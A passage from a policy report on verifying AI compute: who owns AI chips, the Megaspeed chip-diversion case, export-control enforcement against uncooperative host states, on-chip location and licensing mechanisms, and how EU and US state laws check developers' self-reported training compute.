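Heim and Egan suggested two remedies in 2023. American providers would report every six months how much compute they rent to each region, so that an unexplained rise in small rentals from one country would stand out. Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold. They could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows which entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

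Neither remedy is complete. Regional totals can show a trend without identifying anyone, and they would count a Chinese customer that rents through a company in Singapore in the wrong region. Private set intersection would find a customer that used the same name with three providers, but it would miss one that used three front companies unless the providers also compared owners or payment details.

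## Computing power outside the large cloud companies

Cloud providers can check only the chips they rent to others. A company that runs its own chips has no provider to screen it, and a small provider may do the screening badly. The amount of compute outside this oversight depends first on who owns the chips.

### Who owns AI compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, which the table uses to convert between shares and quantities.

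| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest US owners | About 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | About 1 million | Just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 852,000 (811,000–866,000) | About 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | About 550,000 | About 3% |
| Everyone else | About 3.4 million | About 17% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, national laboratories and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives no full breakdown and no separate figure for governments or universities. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of them. Smuggled chips probably belong in this row too, because Epoch AI assumes they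 passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Its median estimate of smuggled computing power, 663,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a fifth of the row.

These estimates are nearly a year old. Epoch AI derives them mainly from chipmakers' revenue, company statements and analysts' views of who buys what. It generally counts a chip once the chipmaker has delivered it, which can be weeks or months before the chip is in use. The five largest owners' share may also have stopped rising, as Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

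Who owns a chip is a poor guide to whether a cloud provider's checks apply to its use. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses many of its chips itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million, most of it belonging to their parent companies. About half of the compute behind the most advanced models therefore has no outside provider, although the individual estimates are rough, with DeepMind's ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million.

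### Four cases with no provider to rely on

SpaceXAI is the clearest example of a developer with its own cluster. Nvidia knows what it sold, the utility meters the electricity, and permit offices and satellite analysts can follow construction, but none of them is required to find out what the chips compute. The developer is responsible for disclosing this. For example, the EU requires it to report a training run above 10^25 operations. A developer that said nothing would therefore be hard to catch without an informant. SpaceX has also begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so billing records may exist for one part of a site and not for another.

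Neoclouds often keep their servers in colocation buildings rather than their own. CoreWeave leases essentially all of the 49 data centers it uses to serve customers, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai. Colocation accounts for roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, according to an opinion article excerpted by Drudge Retort, but that figure is not specific to AI chips.

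A colocation landlord controls the doors and the power supply. If the operator of the 10,000 licensed chips rented its hall, the landlord could notice 250 servers leaving through the loading bay, but would not normally see the tenant's customers or their work. US law requires the exporter to obtain a license, but a law-firm advisory on Mondaq warns that landlords, even foreign ones, may be liable if restricted chips or barred users are in their buildings, including through sub-tenants. It advises them to know which chips they host, who owns and uses them, and what they are used for. This legal risk gives careful landlords a reason to ask questions, but it does not oblige them to report the answers to BIS.

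Governments have announced very large clusters. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 Blackwell chips for a national program in South Korea. Epoch AI's figures for one Texas site imply about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip. At that ratio, the Korean program would have 650,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI owned at the end of 2025. Most of this hardware is still only planned. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, counts roughly 80% of the Grace-Blackwell chips it tracks as announced and just under 5% as deployed.

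A country that exports AI chips can attach conditions to their sale. According to Mondaq's advisory, US agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users. After delivery, the government that owns a state cluster may also enforce the local rules. Other countries can watch the site by satellite and withhold further chips. If the government uses domestically made chips, other countries can only watch, unless it has signed an agreement that allows more.

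A small neocloud has contracts, customers and meters, but it may be an unreliable source because it may need revenue from a forbidden customer or belong to one. Its landlord, lender, server maker and chipmaker each have some of the relevant information, and BIS can request a site visit. The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how much these sources can reveal.

### The Megaspeed case

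Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, but a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) calls it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed's direct owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. The only officers listed in either company's filings are two Singapore citizens, which does not show who ultimately controls the business.

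Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. World Trade Scanner reports that the company quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, and that the chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. C4ADS counted $4.6 billion of imported hardware from 2022 to 2025.

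Two suspicions follow from this. The first is that some of the chips went on to China. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that US officials had noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Nvidia's count of chips at Megaspeed's sites was also about 50,000 short. The second suspicion is that Megaspeed gave Chinese companies concealed access to chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Financial ties add to this second suspicion. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. The Financial Times reported the loan, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

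The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. A joint statement by the two departments in November 2026 announced no charges.

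Sales may have continued after Nvidia's decision. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American reports that more than $800 million of chips were purchased for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, asked whether the list covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian affiliate. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department has not answered.

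Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex, on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. McGuire argues that the listing will do little because it lacks the designation that would extend it to chips made abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips made abroad, and that the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a license. On that reading, the gap mainly affects less powerful chips.

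Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that the press allegations lack verifiable evidence, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. Nvidia denies knowingly selling to customers who would divert its chips and has formed a committee to oversee export compliance. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

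Nobody has yet proved in court that any Megaspeed chips reached China. A shortfall at known sites is strong grounds for inquiry, but some chips could have been in storage or at a site that the count missed. Chinese companies' use of chips in Malaysia would also not have been clearly illegal at the time, because BIS did not set out its stricter reading of the old rules until November 2026. BIS can add a company to the Entity List without a conviction, because a listing is an administrative judgment about risk.

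Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating possibly inaccurate declarations in server purchases since February 2025, and the inquiry into Megaspeed and six individuals is still open, according to The Business Times' *黄循财总理：新加坡就芯片出口管制执法与美国合作，对Megaspeed的调查仍在继续*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that some of the chips never physically entered Singapore. He also said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

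Malaysia let Speedmatrix import chips without a permit. Since July 2025, companies have needed one to export advanced American AI chips from the country, and the trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix. Customs officers are checking whether chips left anyway, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Any chips exported since the rule took effect would have left without the required Malaysian permit, whether or not the export also broke US law.

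### What each check could have revealed

Seller checks had the most evidence available at the start. The buyer had no revenue in 2023 and wanted billions of dollars of hardware, its parent was new, and much of the equipment came through the subsidiary of a sanctioned company. Any of these facts should have prompted a closer look at who was paying and who would use the chips. But there was often at least one company between Nvidia and the buyer, and a "no sell" list based on company names can miss a subsidiary or a purchase through a server maker.

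It was unclear even who ran the company. Khaleej Times cites media reports that the managing director left in late 2023. The company says she left in August 2025, and BIS agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's police later concluded that she had deliberately given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found too little evidence to charge her over the server declarations. A seller that checked only the company register could have misjudged who was in charge.

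Site visits offered the best chance of finding missing chips, provided that inspectors went to the right buildings. An end-use check in Singapore could test documents and answers, but it could not count servers in Malaysia or Indonesia. A small sample there would have been enough. At $25,000 or more per chip, $4.6 billion buys at most 184,000 chips, so a shortfall of 50,000 would be at least 27% of the stock. An inspector who checked ten chips chosen at random from the delivery list would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The spending and shortfall figures may not cover exactly the same period, but the chance of detection is high enough to allow for some mismatch.

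Customer checks are relevant to the second suspicion, but Megaspeed was the provider, so the company under investigation would have been responsible for asking who was using its chips. An outside auditor with access to its contracts could have identified the largest users and asked who was behind them. The loan from Alibaba's subsidiary would also have been relevant, because a lender with a claim on the whole business may have influence that a shareholder register does not show.

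Location checks could have distinguished between the two suspicions. Chips that had gone to China would have failed, and tens of thousands of failures would have been hard to explain as repairs. Chips in Malaysia that Chinese customers used remotely would have passed. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could not have covered all of Megaspeed's chips, because Megaspeed offers H100 systems as well as newer ones and the tool does not yet attest H100s.

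### Ways to close the gap

Registration would require anyone who holds more than a set amount of compute to declare the chips, their location and their owner, and to report transfers. Unlike a registry based on chips' keys, a register of holders needs no special hardware, so it could include old chips and Huawei's. It is useful because declarations can be compared with sellers' records. If the operator in the running example secretly sold 2,000 of its 10,000 chips, it would have to either declare 8,000 and explain the difference, or declare 10,000 and risk being caught by a physical count.

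The register would have a manageable number of entries. The 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row of the ownership table could belong to at most 3,400 holders with 1,000 or more each, and the real number would be much lower because many owners hold less than that and others far more. The threshold would have to apply to the combined holdings of all companies under one ultimate parent. Otherwise a group like Megaspeed's, with companies in at least three countries, could divide its holdings to stay below it. A register would not reveal smugglers who declare nothing, and each government can compel declarations only on its own territory, unless an exporting country makes registration a condition of the sale.

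A government could require colocation landlords to identify large tenants, keep a list of their equipment and log servers as they arrive and leave. This would give regulators a source of information other than the chips' owner. Because one landlord may serve many tenants, rules for a few landlords could cover many small neoclouds. However, landlords have commercial reasons not to question good customers, and the law would have to override their confidentiality agreements. These rules would also not cover a developer that owns its building.

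Chip sellers can act faster than governments. The Legal 500 notes that a supplier can cut off a buyer before any government lists it, which may leave a buyer that has done nothing wrong with no public reason to contest. Nvidia now requires some foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that it will also appoint a chief compliance officer who answers to the board as well as the chief executive. Enforcement by sellers is still a weak guarantee for regulators, because a seller loses revenue when it enforces its own conditions, and Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover companies that use their chips themselves.

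Of these options, only chip features could report directly from a cluster that one company owns, houses and uses. Location checks are the closest to ready, and neither the location tracking nor the inventory monitoring that Eastland describes in the Chip Security Act requires a cloud provider. Metering and workload attestation, which could show what the owner does with its chips, are still years away. Until then, an owner that keeps its chips in an approved location but uses them for a prohibited purpose is likely to escape notice unless an employee reports it.

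### How much small holders matter

The developers of the most advanced models each used between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a fleet of 10,000 H100s is between 0.6% and 1.6% of what one of them used. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs 32,500 H100s. At most about 105 holders in the last row of the table could own that many, so an authority that cared only about the largest runs could ignore nearly everyone else.

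Owners with much less computing power could still train models with older capabilities. Epoch AI says that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. If "dozens" means 24 to 50, each run needs 20,000 to 42,000 H100-equivalents. The licensed fleet could complete one such run by taking two to four times as long. Running a finished model takes even fewer chips.

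Small holdings can also add up. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China have slightly more computing power than SpaceXAI used in December 2025. Even scattered among hundreds of buyers, they could run finished models for many developers. A register designed to catch the largest training runs would miss almost all of these buyers. A register meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold every year, and so list a growing number of lawful owners.

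## Enforcement where the host state refuses to cooperate

A government that needs declarations, searches or prosecutions abroad depends on the host state, and host states fail to help for different reasons. Some lack the laws, staff or records to enforce a foreign compute rule. Others could enforce it but profit from its evasion, and a few oppose the rule itself.

| Host state | What it withholds | What still works |
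|---|---|---|
| Too weak to enforce | Records and prosecutions | Sellers' records, remote location checks, visits by foreign inspectors |
| Tolerates evasion for profit | Effort, and sometimes records | Location checks, customer records that sellers demand, penalties on the country and its companies |
| Opposes the rule | Entry, records and network access | Refusal of further chips, records and informants outside the country, satellite images |

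### Too weak, or unwilling

A host state may know little about the AI chips entering its territory. Malaysia requires no license to import them. According to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers. Malaysian officials want the list so that they can register the chips and check whether any leave the country.

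The US government may not have a complete list of sales to give, because many sales before November 2026 required no filing with BIS. The new license applications and monthly reports should cover later sales.

This kind of weakness is fairly easy to remedy. Sellers can supply names, BIS officers can visit with the government's consent, and location checks need only an open network from the host. Punishing offenders is harder. Reuters reported that Johari could not see which law would let him investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, if it had bought chips for its own use in data centers. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he also said that he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

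The same facts would fit a government that profits from not enforcing the rules. About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate that the new US rule could cut Malaysian growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That loss is small for an economy growing about 5% a year, but it would fall on a few powerful companies. YTL Power, which owns one of Nvidia's Malaysian cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value within days of the Megaspeed revelations.

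By sharing its evidence, Washington could find out whether Malaysia is a weak state or one committed to tolerating evasion. If Malaysia received a list of buyers and shipping records and still opened no case, ignorance would no longer explain its inaction. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about the matter. Malaysia has since promised to tell data center operators not to serve the newly blacklisted firms, and its second finance minister said "we will comply". So far Malaysia looks more like a weak state responding to pressure, although it made these promises only after the scandal broke.

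Where a government tolerates evasion, location checks can still expose chips that leave the country, because the replies come from the operator's machines rather than the state. They don't detect operators who keep the chips in place and rent them to barred customers, which is more convenient. To detect this, sellers have to require customer records as a condition of sale. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, The Straits Times reports. BIS now says a license was always necessary when that share was more than half.

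### The 2022 policy on blocked inspections

By October 2022, China had not allowed BIS to carry out an end-use check for more than two years. On 7 October Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, issued a memorandum that set deadlines for host governments. Axelrod (2023) described the procedure to Congress:

1. BIS asks the host government to arrange a check, and the government has 60 days to make it possible.
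2. If the check has not taken place by then, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters can no longer use license exceptions to supply it, and they must file export data on every shipment of goods to it.
3. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may put the company on the stricter Entity List.

The licensed fleet of 10,000 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in those 120 days, four times the EU threshold.

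Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that BIS only starts the last step, and a committee of several departments then decides. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), that committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. BIS amended its regulations on the same day so that a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate can itself justify listing the company.

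The policy therefore penalizes companies for what their governments do, which is hard on innocent companies. It also gives companies that need American goods a strong reason to press their ministries to let the inspectors in.

This worked in China. BIS put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List on the first day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and their second 60-day period began immediately. BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in about seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 130 within a year. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* records that BIS took 27 entities off the list after verifying them. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the agency had added 31 Chinese parties in 2023 because of late checks.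 These are probably the original 31, counted by fiscal year. If so, BIS hardly had to use the threat in China again that year.

Russia did not respond in the same way. BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The United States had already been denying licenses for controlled exports to Russia since February 2022, so Russian companies had little access left to lose.

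The checks in China were also limited in quality and number. China has to approve each check, which must take place within 180 days of shipment, whereas officers elsewhere can usually check goods for up to five years. A Chinese buyer that kept its chips in place for six months could then move them without risking a check. Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2022), said that China's commerce ministry had sometimes allowed inspectors only half a day. In four hours an inspector could test 59 chips at about four minutes each, but would have no time to trace missing ones.

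The 130 checks that BIS made in China in the policy's first year covered all kinds of goods. If Chinese companies received all of the nearly 900,000 AI chips that the United States approved for them between December 2025 and May 2026, Grunewald's rate of 70 inspections a month per million chips would require about 760 inspections a year for those chips alone, nearly six times as many.

The threat of listing also depends on BIS carrying it out, and its record is uneven. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers could not complete 94 of the 676 checks because companies would not cooperate, access was restricted or firms could not be found. Only 8 of the 94 led BIS to add companies to the Unverified List. BIS guidelines leave that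 step to staff judgment, but staff told the auditors that they should have nominated companies in 19 more cases. One of those companies had ignored the officers' request and had no office in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods.

The policy appears to remain in force. The July 2026 version of the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still warns that a company may end up on either list if someone prevents BIS from completing a check. Undoing the amendment to the regulations would take a new rule, but the deadlines come from a memorandum, which officials can set aside more easily.

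For much of 2026, BIS did not use the final penalty. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that BIS added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, after adding some every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. A Chinese ministry that delayed a check during those months had less reason to fear the consequences. BIS had resumed by November with the Megaspeed listings, but those were for suspected diversion, not a blocked inspection.

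### China's objection to chip tracking

China has objected to the technology as well as to the visits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, it demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents, according to TRT World (2025). The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took as a reference to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also claimed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely, attributing this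 to unnamed American AI experts.

Nvidia said its chips have no "backdoors" that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Tang's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025), an Associated Press report. This denies remote control but leaves open whether a chip could help establish its own location, since a chip can sign a challenge without giving the sender any control over it. A remote shutdown feature would give someone that control, but no public evidence shows that the H20 has one.

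A suspicious government can read Fleet Intelligence's source code but cannot verify the chip's circuits in the same way. If that doubt led China to ban tracked chips from its data centers, the United States would keep those chips out of China without any enforcement, but Nvidia would lose the sales and Chinese buyers would have more reason to choose Huawei.

The objection also shows how a location requirement could fail after a lawful sale. China could order its operators to keep the chips off foreign networks on data-security grounds, and each operator could then tell BIS that it was obeying local law.

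### Pressure from outside

Without the host's help, an exporting country can still make evasion expensive. In the rule of November 2026, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider several consequences:

- restrictions on imports into the United States;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower standing for the country in the US export control system, which generally means stricter licensing;
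- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign people and companies involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not said how much evasion a government can allow, or for how long, before BIS considers the government to be tolerating it. This vagueness lets BIS negotiate case by case but gives a government like Malaysia's little guidance on how much enforcement is enough. BIS also offers rewards. It has announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies may receive advanced chips there without a license, citing the country's commitment to prevent diversion.

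These measures put the most pressure on a country that wants more American chips and trades heavily with the United States. They put less pressure on China, whose companies already need licenses wherever they are. But BIS has been approving some sales to China again since January 2026, so it could threaten to stop.

Refusing to supply more chips does not stop the installed ones from working. Under the earlier assumption that owners retire a fifth of their chips each year, the operator of the 10,000 chips would still have 4,000 after three years, and it would probably keep its chips longer if it could not replace them.

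Withholding repairs and software updates would add to the pressure, again slowly. If 5% of the chips failed beyond local repair each year, about 8,100 of the 10,000 would still work after four years, and the operator could take spare parts from the rest. Old software would keep running, although it would gradually fall behind new AI models and accumulate security flaws. The November rule gives BIS some power over this support, because its data center control extends to associated software and technology, according to National Law Review.

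Satellites can show whether a large site in a hostile country is still growing after chip sales stop, but not whether its chips came from Nvidia or Huawei.

### Can the chip enforce the rule itself?

All these pressures act on people who want something from the exporter. A hardware-enabled mechanism could, in principle, act on the chip directly, even in a country that admits no inspectors, because the rule is built into the chip.

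Location checks do not stop a hostile state from using chips it already holds. The state controls the building and the network and can keep the chips offline, so BIS would get no reply from any of the 10,000 chips. That would justify listing the operator or refusing it more chips, but it would not recover any of them. Over four years at 40% of peak speed, the fleet could still perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five training runs at the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

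With renewable licenses, an operator that stopped responding would lose computing capacity, because a chip that received no new license would stop or slow down. With 30-day licenses, the whole fleet could do at most 2.6 × 10^25 more operations, about a twentieth as much. This is the best argument for on-chip controls where the host state is hostile, but it holds only if the state's own laboratories cannot break the lock. No AI chip on sale has been shown to withstand such an attempt.

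A hostile state could also refuse to buy chips with such a lock, as China's complaint about remote shutdown suggests. The lock would therefore matter most for smuggled chips, because smugglers cannot negotiate the terms of the hardware they steal or divert. A buyer in Shenzhen would have chips that stopped working when the licenses ran out, but it could turn to Chinese chips or to the older Nvidia chips already in circulation, which have no lock.

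### Do governed chips have to be located?

If the lock on a chip were strong enough, an authority might not need to know where the chip was. A limit on cluster size or number of operations applies in every country, and a chip that reliably enforced the limit would do so in a secret building as well as in a declared one. The host state would then not have to reveal where its military data centers are, and having to reveal this may be its strongest objection to being monitored.

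How far this holds depends on the kind of tamper resistance. An enclosure that only leaves traces of tampering would still require a record of where every chip was, because an inspector has to find the chip and examine it to see them. Only a device that reliably disables the chip when someone tampers with it could work without that record, and such a device is much harder to build.

Whether a chip breaks a rule may also depend on where it is. An export limit bars chips from certain countries and owners, so a chip in a barred country breaks it even if it isn't training anything. Whoever issues renewable licenses would still need to check chips' locations to have grounds for refusing renewal.

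Scher and Thiergart make locating chips the first of their example goals for an international agreement, as a step toward ruling out large training runs. In their approach, states would first locate the chips through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories. Cameras in the data centers or secure features in the chips would then show whether any of them moved. They note that remote checks might reveal only a chip's general location, a possible compromise for a state that would not disclose an address. Their main worry is theft of the chip's private key.

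### Agreements between rivals

Under an export control, the host government has promised nothing, but in an agreement between rival states, each government has promised to answer. If China had accepted a limit on its compute in return for a limit on American compute, a missing reply would be a breach that China had to explain, and the United States could respond by suspending its own limit.

A treaty that relied on on-chip mechanisms would require the United States and China to trust them even on chips the other had designed. American officials would need confidence that Huawei's chips reported their use accurately, and Chinese officials that Nvidia's had no hidden off-switch and leaked no secrets. China's summons of Nvidia in 2025 shows how far the two countries are from that trust. An exporter can impose a feature that the buyer distrusts and accept some lost sales, but a treaty that depended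 on such a feature would probably never be signed.

Scher and Thiergart emphasize access over finished technology. States could start inspecting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if both sides agreed, while on-chip mechanisms need better security first. Some checks would reveal little. For example, inspectors would need physical access, but not anyone's code, to confirm that chips worked in groups of 128 with only a slow connection to the outside. Such a connection is fast enough to answer users' text requests but too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. At that size, 10,000 chips would form about 78 groups.

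Checking the content of the work is harder. Re-running declared work would require computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Both governments would still have to confirm that the device did only what they had agreed.

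Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls can help such an agreement by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own chips. If those countries succeeded, the agreement would need their participation and would have to cover chips that had never been subject to American rules.

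## Whether domestic regulation needs hardware mechanisms

A government that regulates developers within its own borders has few of these problems. It can demand documents, question staff under oath, search offices with a warrant and fine a company that lies, and its courts have jurisdiction over the company's assets. Domestic regulation would need a chip feature only if the feature added something to those powers.

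Hardware mechanisms might help verify the compute figures that domestic regulation depends on. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order and the UK's voluntary testing scheme, and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every training run.

### How present laws get their information

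Four laws now place duties on developers of the most capable models, and each uses a training-compute threshold to help decide whom it covers.

| Law | Compute threshold | In force | What the developer supplies | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Enforcement since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, technical documentation | The Commission, by request or by testing the model |
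| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | No routine outside check |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration, but with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new state office |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same as in New York | An independent auditor, every year |

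None of the four requires a hardware mechanism. New York may come closest, because Governor Kathy Hochul is considering "kill switches" that could isolate or turn off an advanced model acting out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Even a kill switch might not need a special chip, since a developer could probably comply with software that shuts down its own servers.

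The EU collects the most information about compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations. It must also document the model's number of parameters, training operations, training time and known or estimated energy use, and supply the documents on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

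The three state laws share a template, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California and New York laws, developers assess and disclose their own risks, while Illinois adds independent verification, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York will also have some outside review from a new center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

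The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to show its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict notes and copies. The developer may also redact the audit report before sending it to the state.

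However, the audit covers only developers above the threshold, and under the state laws each developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The Illinois disclosure statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a transparency report must give details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law does not list a compute figure for either document, although the state agency may ask for more information. A developer that wrongly concluded its model took less than 10^26 operations would still owe the filings and the audit, and the state could fine it for omitting them. But if it had trained no other model above the threshold, the state would receive no filing or audit report that might reveal the mistake.

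National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum. This would help an investigator, but it is lawyers' advice rather than a legal duty. New York could require the memorandum, because its new office has the power to make rules, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's legislature also dropped a cost test that would have been easier to check than an operation count, because an accountant can check costs against invoices, which don't list operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final law adopted California's definition, which has no cost test.

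### How a false figure could come to light

Suppose a developer in France rents 10,000 H100s, the same number as in the licensed fleet, and trains one model on them for 60 days at 40% of peak speed. The run takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. The developer declares 8 × 10^24, just below it, and so avoids the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

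The true run and the declared one would leave very different records:

| Record | True run | Run as declared |
|---|---|---|
| Time on 10,000 chips at 40% of peak | 60 days | 23 days |
| Chip-hours | 14.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Cloud bill at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | $28.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Electricity at 14 MW | 20,200 MWh | 7,900 MWh |
| Training text for a model with 250 billion parameters | 13.7 trillion tokens | 5.3 trillion tokens |

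The cloud bill would be the easiest record to get, because the provider holds a copy. It lists hours, so it sets only an upper limit on operations. The developer could explain the extra hours by claiming that the chips ran at 16% of their peak speed, or that most of the time went to other experiments.

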